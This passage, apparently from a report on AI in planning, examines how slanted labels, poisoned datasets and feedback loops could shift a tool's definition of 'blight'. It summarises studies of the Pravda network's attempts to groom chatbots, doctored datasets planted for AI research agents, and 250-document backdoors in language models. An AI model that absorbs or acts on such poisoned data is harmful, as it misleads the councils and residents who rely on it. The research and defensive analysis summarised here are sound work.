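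Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025). Working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeated each prompt, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixing answers that repeated a false claim with those that flagged it as false.

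Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids, which are topics that reputable sources barely cover. Almost all the answers citing Pravda came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not reported, so the chatbots used what little they could find. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They call the result preliminary, which is fair for a test of 13 prompts on one day in April 2025.

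Later work partly supports them. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. But the Pravda network supplied only 1% of those hostile citations, most of which went to overt Russian state media and institutions. Exposure did not rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign. In a small test by journalists at the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries, although its German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years (Centrum.cz, *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*).

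Data voids are only part of the explanation. In the Latvian data, hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where better material should have been plentiful. The Latvian study counted citations of any hostile source, while Alyukov and colleagues traced particular false claims, so both results may be right. The failure rate was far higher on topics chosen because they lacked reputable coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on such topics.

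These tests all look at answers, and most of the effects they found probably came from live web search. It is harder to establish whether the network's pages have got into training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) checked Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of its billions of pages, and developers filter the archive before they use it. DFRLab could not get a large Meta model to reproduce text from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive had nearly 10,000 pages from it. The same model did reproduce an article from the state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and the archive had stored that article at least 17 times.

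Some developers now look for this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training pipeline that excludes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Blocking known domains helps less when the material comes through other sites. Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited Pravda sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, and many models train on Wikipedia.

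The network is therefore good evidence that an outsider can publish on an enormous scale, but only weak evidence that volume alone changes what models answer. The data-void explanation is more worrying for planning, because very few reputable sources discuss whether a particular terrace in a medium-sized town is run-down. An assistant that searched the open web might find only a handful of pages, and an interested party could have written most of them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids deliberately. A tool that searches only the council's own documents avoids this problem.

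### Poisoned datasets and AI research agents

Planning authorities also commission research on subjects such as housing need and traffic. Some of that work now goes to AI agents, which are language models that can find and download files and run code. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tests whether an outsider could mislead such agents by leaving a doctored dataset for them to find.

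Researchers took a real dataset for each of five topics, including police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia and the safety of self-driving cars. They altered each dataset to make two versions, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. They gave each version a misleading description and put it on sites for sharing research data. They then asked three commercial agents to research the topics, without mentioning any dataset. To avoid spreading false data, they kept the files private but made them look public to the agents.

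The agents retrieved the doctored data in 84% of 450 runs. The final write-up presented the false finding without a caveat in about half of the runs (49.56%), and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6%. The two versions succeeded about equally often, so an attacker could push a conclusion in either direction. Prompts that told the agents to be more critical made the attack less successful but did not help them recognise it. When an agent found both the real and the doctored dataset, it sometimes questioned the methods behind the real one.

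Nobody has yet reported this attack outside an experiment, and Gyevnár and colleagues describe it as unobserved. A real attacker would also have to get the dataset noticed among many others. However, the most effective defence they tried may be weaker than its results suggest. It required the agents to run a set of checks on where data came from, and no attack then succeeded completely. But the checks relied partly on finding impossible values and conflicts with related datasets, and a dataset with only a slight bias might contain neither.

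If an agent uses a bad dataset once, it produces one bad study, but its working definitions do not change. The damage lasts longer if someone trains a model on the data or copies it into other datasets. Lautman gives an example in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*. Natural Earth, a free map dataset, lists Russia as the sovereign of occupied Crimea. A Ukrainian software engineer asked three chatbots for maps of Ukraine, and all three coloured Crimea as Russian. He attributes this partly to the Natural Earth label, which thousands of other maps and programs have inherited. Lautman treats the label as part of a deliberate campaign. Whether or not it was, one entry on a disputed question spread to many products whose makers never considered the question.

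### Contractors, vendors and staff

There is least public evidence about the people with the best access. Hershkovitz lists corporate competitors and insiders among those who could plausibly poison a labelling process, but labelling firms and their clients have little reason to publicise an incident.

Contracted labellers, who may be few, write labels that go straight into training. The Montréal street model had only twelve labellers, so each had roughly a twelfth of the influence over the result. That is several times the 1% that ruined SpamBayes, though the two systems are too different for a close comparison. The Montréal labellers were residents who volunteered and had no evident stake in the outcome. A council that hired a surveying firm to grade houses for blight, under a contract that might run for years, would want to know who else the firm worked for.

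Neither the council nor a local land buyer can directly change a vendor's updates. When a vendor replaces the underlying model, every council using it gets a slightly different working definition on the same day. To control that change, an attacker would have to influence the vendor's training data, as the Pravda network tries to do with far greater resources than most property developers have. Vendor updates are therefore more likely to change the definition by accident than through an attack.

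A corrupt council officer has simpler options than poisoning a model, such as recommending approval, but a recommendation carries the officer's name and applies to one site. A batch of slightly generous labels affects applications that other officers will handle, perhaps after the person responsible has left. Outsiders can also influence a model through honest staff. If a developer refines a tool using officers' corrections, and a consultant persuades those officers over several years that peeling paint indicates serious decay, the tool will eventually treat peeling paint the same way.

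### Which systems keep what they receive

Flooding a consultation does not change the definition a tool applies if the tool runs a fixed model on a fixed prompt and discards each submission after processing it. This is true of PlanAI, if its makers' account is right, and probably of most consultation tools built the same way, although vendor updates can still change the definitions they apply.

Tools that retrieve past cases have weaker protection, because a document can affect answers until someone removes it from the store. Suppose an applicant's planning statement calls a house derelict, the officer's report repeats the word, and the council grants permission. The tool may later retrieve the file as a precedent, with the applicant's description now in an official document. How easily this happens depends on whether the store includes submissions from applicants and objectors as well as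 decisions and policies, and on whether it records who wrote what.

A scoring model has no protection if its owner regularly retrains it on complaints, user corrections or a contractor's labels. The knife-crime and child-protection models that Veale and colleagues heard about are broadly similar, although their labels came mainly from official records. A council considering such a model for housing conditions or enforcement should assume that people with a stake in the result can influence its training.

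Councils also keep records for longer than they keep software. The people who wrote the old representations used to refine PlanAI had no reason to expect that use. Representations submitted in 2026, including machine-written ones, could be used to test another tool in 2031. The labels would again come from officers' summaries, so a slanted submission could influence that tool only to the extent that it had first influenced an officer.

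## How small biased contributions add up

Suppose a land buyer supplies 5% of the labelled examples in every update cycle. Drift injection works only if these examples shift the model's decision boundary over time instead of losing their effect.

Ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out when many judgments are averaged. In the invented city, a model treats parcels scoring below 40 as blighted. If officers' personal cut-offs scatter around 40 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 independent judgments will typically be off by about 1 point, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.1. A bias in one direction doesn't shrink as more labels are added. If one label in twenty comes from someone who uses a cut-off of 70, the average cut-off is 1.5 points too high however many labels the city collects.

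A bias that survives averaging does not necessarily grow from year to year. If 5% of next year's labels are biased in the same way, they might add to this year's shift or only repeat it, depending on where the other 95% come from.

### A simple model of the cut-off

A short formula shows the difference. It is an illustration and does not describe any real system.

Let C(now) be the cut-off that the system applies today and C(next) the cut-off after the next update. A share a of the new examples is biased and reflects a cut-off T that the attacker wants. Honest labellers supply the rest. Left to their own judgment they would use the original cut-off, C₀, but they may also follow the system's last cut-off, and f measures how far they do so, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the new cut-off is a weighted average of the cut-offs behind the labels, then

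C(next) = (1 − a)[f C(now) + (1 − f) C₀] + aT

The line comes to rest when C(next) equals C(now). Writing C* for that resting point on both sides and solving gives

C* = C₀ + a(T − C₀) / (1 − (1 − a)f)

The numerator, a(T − C₀), is the shift after one update. The denominator falls from 1 when f = 0 to a when f = 1, so feedback multiplies the first shift by a factor between 1 and 1/a. With a 5% share, feedback can multiply the shift by at most 20.

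For the invented city, C₀ = 40, T = 70 and a = 5%.

| Extent to which honest labellers follow the system (f) | After 1 cycle | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| 0.5 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 0.9 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 70 |

If the honest labellers ignore the system, the cut-off moves to 41.5 at the first update and their independent labels keep it there, even if the attacker carries on for decades. If they follow the system completely, each shift feeds into their next labels, and the cut-off eventually reaches 70, the attacker's own figure. Half the gap closes in about 13.5 cycles, which is a little over a year with monthly updates and more than 13 years with annual ones.

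Every row starts at 41.5 because the system and the honest labellers agree at first. A council that measured the line after one update could not tell from that figure whether it would stop there or go on to 70. Raising f from 0 to 0.5 adds only 1.4 points to the resting point, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds nearly 20. Even a small amount of independent judgment therefore keeps the resting point much lower.

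The value of f also determines how long the error lasts if the attacker stops. With a = 0, the remaining error is multiplied by f in each cycle. At f = 0 the next update removes it entirely, and at f = 0.9 half of it disappears in about 6.6 cycles. At f = 1 it never goes away, because honest labellers reproduce the attacker's line.

A larger share has a larger effect. If one of a team of twelve labellers is corrupt, a is about 8.3%. The city's cut-off then settles at 42.5 when the others work independently, but at 54.3 when f = 0.9.

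The formula treats every label as equally influential, but common learning methods give far more weight to cases near the line, so a is best understood as the biased share of borderline cases, not of all cases. The formula also assumes that the city retrains only on the latest labels and accepts biased labels however extreme they are.

### Labels that have to look reasonable

The most important assumption is that extreme labels are accepted, because drift injection depends on each example being defensible on its own. Someone labelling houses by a cut-off of 70 would have to call a house scoring 65 "blighted" while the system's cut-off was still near 40, and an officer who checked that house would probably object.

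Suppose instead that a label passes unchallenged only if it reflects a cut-off at most d points above the system's current one. T then becomes C(now) + d, and the resting point becomes

C* = C₀ + ad / ((1 − a)(1 − f))

With a = 5% and d = 5, the cut-off settles at about 40.3 when f = 0 and 42.6 when f = 0.9. When f = 1 it never settles, and climbs by 0.25 points per cycle for as long as the attack lasts. Reaching 70 would take 120 cycles, which is ten years with monthly updates or 120 years with annual ones. An attacker therefore has to choose between moving the cut-off quickly and using labels that nobody questions.

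With f = 0, the shift in this version is d × a/(1 − a). Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved a limit of the same form for a real type of security software. The software computes the average of the web requests it has accepted and flags any new request that lies more than a set distance, the radius, from that average. Because the software keeps updating the average, an attacker can send unusual requests that fall within the radius and gradually move the average towards a harmful request that would otherwise have been flagged.

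Kloft and Laskov measured the drag in radii. If the attacker controls all the incoming data and the software keeps a fixed number of requests, n, then i attack requests can move the average by i/n radii, so the movement grows linearly without limit. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of the data and the honest requests keep arriving independently, the expected movement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however many attempts the attacker makes. For an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, that limit is about 0.053 radii.

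The tests used 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. With full control of the data, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of the initial training points. With partial control, the calculated share needed for success ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, as the theory predicted.

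The limit applies to software that accepts every honest request. In practice, once the average has moved far enough, the software rejects some honest requests as abnormal, which weakens the pull back towards the original position. Kloft and Laskov added a rule that stops the learning if the software rejects too many honest requests. With a ceiling of 0.5% on these false alarms, the limit for a 5% attacker rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. A council could create the same problem by automatically deleting labels that disagree sharply with its model. As the model drifted, a growing share of the deleted labels would be honest.

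Keeping old data also slows an attack. If the software never discards a request, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the movement falls from i/n to ln(1 + i/n), where n is now the number of requests it started with. Starting from 1,000 requests, an attacker in full control would need about 1,700 more to move the average by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three, compared with 1,000 and 3,000 when the software discards old requests. But software that keeps everything also adapts slowly to real change. If a city kept every blight label since 1990, its model would be hard to poison, but a new housing standard would take years to affect the model's results.

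None of this shows whether a slow attack is better for the attacker than a fast one. Researchers faced the same question with software that monitors traffic across whole computer networks. The software learns the main patterns of ordinary traffic and flags departures from them, and an attacker can add junk traffic beforehand so that a later attack looks ordinary. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested such attacks and developed a defence. In the group's related tests on a research network called Abilene, increasing traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% raised the share of attacks that the software missed from 4% to 24%.

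The group's *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* compared quick poisoning with a gradual version called Boiling Frog, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice water slowly heating. The gradual version needed much less junk traffic and took only moderately longer. Of the older experiments, this one is closest to drift injection in its timing, and it suggests that attackers can use less data if they spread the attack over a longer period. But the software learned directly from the traffic, without officers labelling it, so it lacked the independent judgments that limit the shift when f is low.

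### Feedback without an attacker

There is no published measurement of f in planning, but research on policing shows how strong feedback can become. Predictive policing software sends patrols to areas where past records suggest there will be crime. The patrols record the crime they find, and the software learns from those records. Since officers can find crime only where they go, the software partly determines its own training data.

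Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

If crime occurs on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, the second should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets practically all of them. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the patrols settle at a random split rather than an even one, and the number of balls of each colour in the urn at the start affects which splits are likely. A temporary bias in the early records can therefore have a lasting effect, much as the attacker's line persists in the cut-off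 model when f = 1.

The researchers then added crimes reported by residents, which enter the records regardless of where police patrol. These reports act like independent labels, and they greatly reduce the error without removing it. When they count as much as the crimes that patrols discover, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the second area about 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. When the reports have only a tenth of the total weight, the formula gives it 62.4%.

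A simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, gave a similar result. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them when the software used only what patrols discovered. Adding residents' reports brought its share closer to 56.7%. The researchers could correct the error by discarding records in proportion to how often patrols visited an area. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the software discards 90% of the records of crimes they discover there.

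Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at its true rate, and they acknowledge that this is generous. The assumption would be even less realistic for a system under attack, because someone who can flood a council with complaints can corrupt the data that should keep the system accurate.

The feedback in the policing model also differs from f. Officers report truthfully what they find, without copying the software's opinion, but the software decides where they look. In the cut-off model, the honest labels themselves follow the system because officers defer to it. A housing department could have the same problem as the police if its inspectors visited only the houses that its software flagged. It would get no new labels from the streets the software ignored, so it would have no evidence if the software was wrong about them. A department could easily have both problems at once.

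Feedback can also occur without retraining. Once an officer approves a tool's draft and the decision is added to the store of past cases, that decision can influence later drafts. A retrieval tool that uses its own past output as precedent could therefore have a higher f than a model that a council retrains every year on fresh inspections.

A council cannot infer f for PlanAssist from the tool's approval rate, which is above 70%, because officers who judged every case independently would still approve drafts they agreed with. To estimate f, the council would have to give some officers a set of borderline cases with the tool's answers and others the same cases without them, then compare their labels.

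### Models that learn continuously

Some attacks do more damage because of the order in which examples arrive. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied simple models that update after every example. They used four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam, with 400 examples in each training stream. Their attacker knew the learning method, any defences and the whole stream in advance, and could alter a limited number of examples to make the model less accurate.

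Attacks that took account of the order of the training examples generally worked better than attacks that ignored it or just reversed some labels. The models were easier to damage when only the final version counted than when every version along the way did. The same was true when the learning rate, meaning how much each new example can change the model, fell quickly over time. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that in both situations the result depends heavily on relatively few examples, and recommend methods that avoid this, such as averaging recent versions of the model.

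This is mildly reassuring for planning, because a council uses each version of a model as it goes live, which is closer to the harder case for the attacker. A land buyer would also know far less than the attacker in these experiments. But the buyer only needs to move one line, not make the whole model inaccurate.

Some defences may only slow an attacker down. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) calls a defence weak if a simple attack succeeds with few examples, and strong if no attack succeeds with any number of them. Kloft and Laskov's limit on the attacker's share is strong by this definition if the attacker's goal lies beyond the limit, but an attacker who wants only a small shift may still achieve it.

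The effects of poisoned data can also build up without visible change until the model suddenly fails. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on small photographs in ten categories, then exposed it to 1,000 updates with subtly altered images. Its accuracy stayed within the normal range, at 82.09%. One further update, on a batch of 100 unaltered images, cut it to 27.66%. Without the earlier updates, a poisoned batch cut accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

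Even if the attacker had altered every image in those 1,000 updates, the altered images would have made up only 4.76% of all the data fed into the model. That is close to the 5% in the invented city, but the two attacks have little else in common. Pang and colleagues wanted a collapse, which any council would notice, and their attacker adjusted each batch to the current state of the model. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) identifies this interaction with the model as the main difference from ordinary poisoning of a fixed dataset. A resident or contractor who submits examples to a council and hears nothing until the next annual update has no such access to the model. The experiment shows that many harmless-looking updates can combine into a large effect, but it provides little evidence of how easily they could change a definition.

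The clearest evidence against gradual poisoning comes from industry. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examines attacks on a neural network that learns how the sensors in an industrial plant normally behave and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. The plant's operators periodically retrain the network on new readings. An attacker who controls a sensor might want to report a low water level while a tank overflows, so they would first try to make the network accept such readings as normal.

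The attacker in this study had large advantages, including full knowledge of the network and its training schedule and the ability to add poison gradually. But readings that triggered an alarm never entered the training data. In tests on artificial data, poisoning worked only for a limited range of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water treatment plant, the network resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

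Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that detectors for physical systems are more robust than those in fields such as image recognition. One plausible reason is that physical laws connect the readings. A falling water level has to match the state of the pumps and valves, so a falsified reading from one sensor conflicts with accurate readings from others. Planning data have some similar connections, since a collapsed roof will usually show in both photographs and repair costs. But no law of physics determines whether a shabby house with a sound roof is blighted, and an attacker injecting drift would use these cases. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that slow poisoning works everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect a blight model to resist it.

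### What 250 documents can do to a language model

All these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Research on larger models has since changed how people think about the share of training data an attacker must control. Earlier studies of language models generally assumed that this share was a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

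Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

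The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training text. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage where a council or its supplier is most likely to add local examples. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

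The experiments do not show that 250 slanted planning documents could redefine blight, because a backdoor faces much less competition from honest data than a contested concept does. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the attacker's share of the documents that do contain it is close to 100% (a is nearly 1 in the cut-off model), however much other text there is. The poisoned model can also learn an exception for the trigger without changing its answers elsewhere.

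Honest labels on similar houses counteract a biased label on a borderline house. In the simple model, 250 biased examples among 5,000 give a = 5% and a cut-off of 41.5 when f = 0. Among 500,000 examples, the same 250 give a cut-off of 40.015. More honest data therefore dilute a shifted definition in a way that they do not dilute a backdoor. This is inferred from how the two attacks work, not from experiments, and large language models may not average their examples as neatly as the formula does.

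Some findings come a little closer to a change of concept. Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wan and others in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. A similar attack might make a planning tool less favourable to proposals that mention a particular estate. That would be a serious bias, but it would be tied to the estate's name, and the tool's treatment of other estates could stay the same.

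The team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, a more targeted change than producing gibberish. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had entered the training set. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

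A direct test for planning would start with honest labels on borderline cases, add slightly biased labels in different numbers and shares over several update cycles, and measure where the model drew the line after each cycle. It would need to vary the amount of honest data separately from the number of biased labels, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors. It would also need at least two groups of honest labellers, one that could see the model's previous answers and one that could not.

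Even for a large language model, there may be little relevant honest data, because little of the original training text is likely to concern blight in any one district. If a supplier then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 local decisions, only 300 of which concern borderline houses, 15 slanted decisions among those 300 make up 5% of the relevant examples.

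## Why accuracy figures and human reviewers miss slow drift

The two most common ways to check an AI tool are to measure how often it gives the right answer and to have officers review its output. According to the fourth premise, neither check reveals that the working definition is changing.

To measure accuracy, a developer runs the model on a test set of labelled cases held back from training and counts how often its answers match the labels. The test set usually comes from the same records as the training data. If someone has been slanting those records, the test labels will be biased in the same direction as the training labels.

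### Test labels from the same stream

In the invented city, an attacker supplies 5% of the labels using a cut-off of 70, and the honest labellers largely follow the system (f = 0.9). Suppose condition scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each cycle's test set has the same mix of labels as its training set. The cut-off formula then gives these results.

| Update cycles | Model's cut-off | Accuracy against that cycle's labels | Accuracy against the original line of 40 |
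|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 45.6 | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 48.2 | 97.8% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 49.9 | 98.0% | 90.1% |

By the original standard, the model is wrong after ten cycles about every parcel between 40 and 48.2, which is 8.2% of the city. But the honest labellers' own cutoff has moved to about 47, so they disagree with the model on only about 1% of parcels. The attacker disagrees with it on nearly 22% but supplies few of the labels. Measured accuracy rises slightly because the honest labels are now closer to the attacker's and labels in the test set contradict each other less often, so a council that watched only this figure would think the tool was improving.

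Real labels can rarely be checked against a known right answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) avoids this problem by using computer-blended photographs of faces. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on 5,000 of these judgments and tested it on 300 new sets.

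The network scored 69% against labels of the kind it had learned from and 66% against the correct answers, so the biased labels overstated its accuracy by three points. The network also called 65% of the sets sad, a more serious fault that neither figure would have revealed. Biased test labels can also understate accuracy. When the researchers trained a network on correct labels with 3% of them switched to "sad", it scored 92% against those labels and 94% against the truth, presumably because it got some cases right that the labels had wrong.

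The size of the network's bias depended on how noisy the labels were. A slant of three percentage points produced a three-point bias when the labels were otherwise correct, but when the labels were random, the same slant made the network output "sad" every time. If labels follow no pattern, a model is right most often by always picking the slightly more common one.

This matters for contested concepts because officers' labels on borderline houses are probably noisy too. If officers split evenly over some type of house, a three-point slant might lead a model to call nearly all such houses blighted, while its measured accuracy on them rose from 50% to 53%. The cut-off formula averages labels smoothly and leaves out this effect, so it may understate how far a small bias can move a real model.

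Test labels can also go wrong without an attacker. One police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a system for predicting where human trafficking happens. The force had very few reports of trafficking until a tip-off led an intelligence officer to look into car washes. After that, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes. The modeller noticed, but the model would probably have scored well in a test against the force's own records, since car washes were where the force had looked.

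### Averages hide the borderline cases

Drift can be hard to see in accuracy figures even when every test label is right. Suppose 5% of a city's houses are borderline and a drifting model reclassifies half of them. Only 2.5% of its decisions change, but in a city of 10,000 houses that is 250 homes, all reclassified in the same direction and perhaps concentrated in the streets that a land buyer wants.

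If the model was 90% accurate before and all 250 new answers are wrong, its accuracy falls to 87.5%, or by a quarter of a percentage point per cycle over ten update cycles. A council that tests the model on 200 random cases should expect chance alone to move the result by about two points, so it could not distinguish even the full ten-cycle drop from chance.

The problem is worse for rare categories. The modeller who described the trafficking system was also designing one to predict car accidents from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. A model can score almost 100% on such data by predicting no crash nearly everywhere, and the modeller said such a score looked great to senior managers. But the system's precision, the share of its crash warnings that were correct, was only 20%.

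*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports a similar result from a small neural network that sorted numbers into a high and a low category. The network was shown as many high numbers as low ones at first, and mostly low ones later. On test data with few high numbers, it was right 94% of the time overall but recognised only 61% of the high ones.

A developer can avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for borderline houses, where the change in the example would affect half the answers. However, people dispute the correct labels for those houses.

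### Nothing happens later to prove a label right

Some predictions can be checked against later events. If a model predicts an accident at a junction tomorrow, the police will know by the day after whether it was right. This kind of test is hard to contaminate, because mislabelling old records does not change whether the accident happened.

Outcomes that take years to appear are less useful for detecting drift. If a council scores families by their risk of homelessness over the next three years and retrains the model annually, three update cycles pass before it can check the first scores. Until then, the council has to rely on labels.

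No later event can show that a house was blighted. The city might find out that the roof collapsed or that the owner made repairs, but people who disagree about blight will also disagree about how much either fact counts. The decision can also destroy evidence. Once a city demolishes a house it has declared blighted, nobody can learn whether the house would have stood for another 50 years.

Public bodies often use an outcome they can record in place of the one they care about. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that his team predicted convictions because it could not observe offending, and he worried that some racial groups might be more likely to be convicted for the same behaviour. A planning department could similarly test its blight model against later demolition orders. But if those orders depend on the model's scores, the model will still seem accurate as it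 drifts.

### One small step at a time

Officers who review a tool's output can judge whether each answer is reasonable without relying on the tool's test labels. This may fail for the reason illustrated by the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Repeating that step thousands of times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

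The same argument works for blight.

1. A parcel with a condition score of 20 is blighted.
2. A difference of one point is too small to decide whether a parcel is blighted.
3. Therefore a parcel scoring 21 is blighted, and so is one scoring 22, and so on up to 100.

Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but everyone can see that it does because the conclusion is absurd. A reviewing officer sees only the individual steps, not the conclusion. Suppose the city's cut-off for blight starts at 40 and rises by half a point in each update cycle. The houses that the tool newly calls blighted in each cycle are at most half a point better than the best ones from the previous cycle, which officers accepted. After 20 cycles the cut-off reaches 50, although nobody has ever had to decide whether a house at 50 belongs in the same category as a house at 40.

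The cumulative drift is harder to see because several council officers share the files, and the one who approved the early cases may have left. Retrieval can also make each step look better supported. If a tool cites a similar recent decision in support of its draft, an officer who checks will find that the decision exists and that the houses are alike.

The paradox arises only when a reviewer compares each case with the last one. A reviewer who compared every house with the original examples, or kept the same standard for 20 years, would object long before the cut-off reached 50. But experiments suggest that people struggle to keep a standard fixed for even an hour.

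### Concepts that widen when examples become rare

The best-known experiments are in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). The participants, all Harvard students, looked at 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who saw a constant share did not change their answers.

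The same shift occurred in a second study, with 39 participants, even though the researchers told them that blue dots would become less common. In a third study, with 91 participants, the researchers told some people to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again. They gave others the same instruction and also offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect. With the money added, the estimated effect was about 30% smaller than with no instruction.

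Later studies tested concepts that people argue about. In one, 48 participants grew more likely to see a threat in ambiguous faces when threatening faces became rare. In another, 84 participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became scarce, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. After a successful clearance programme, housing inspectors could similarly start applying "blighted" to shabby houses they would once have passed.

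Levari and colleagues point out that questions such as whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable have no "objectively correct" answers, so they could not compute the usual accuracy measures. Instead, they compared people's early and late answers to similar items. A council could do the same if it kept some old cases for re-testing.

These experiments support the claim that human standards shift without people intending it, so we can't assume a reviewer's standards stay constant when we use them to measure a tool. The experiments don't show that drift injection works, because participants saw no biased labels and their standards shifted in response to a change in which items they saw.

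The results from people also don't describe how models behave. Albrecht and Spektor found that their network did the opposite, favouring the category that had become common. They also question whether the effect is universal in people, citing research that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

Feedback can reverse the effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot task with 51 people. Each person did the task twice, once with feedback on whether each answer was correct and once without. Without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue dots became rare. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue, probably because most of the errors they were told about were now dots they had wrongly called blue.

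Feedback also made people's answers more alike, because the researchers had decided where blue began. This is useful if the researchers chose the right boundary. If a council trained its officers with feedback from a tool that had already drifted, the officers would agree more closely with each other and with the tool's wrong boundary. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a review of this field, describes an experiment in which researchers told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses. People then became more willing to report a target. False feedback can therefore shift a reviewer's standard much as false labels shift a model's.

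### Reviewers who learn from the tool

Glickman and Sharot tested a situation closer to an officer's. After training the network that called too many faces sad, they had it advise 50 new people. Each person judged 150 sets of faces alone and then 300 with the network. For those 300, they answered first, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own.

At the start, people called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last block of trials with the network, they called 61.4% sad in the first answer they gave for each set, before seeing the network's. Asking officers to record a view before they open the tool's draft is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because earlier drafts may already have influenced that view.

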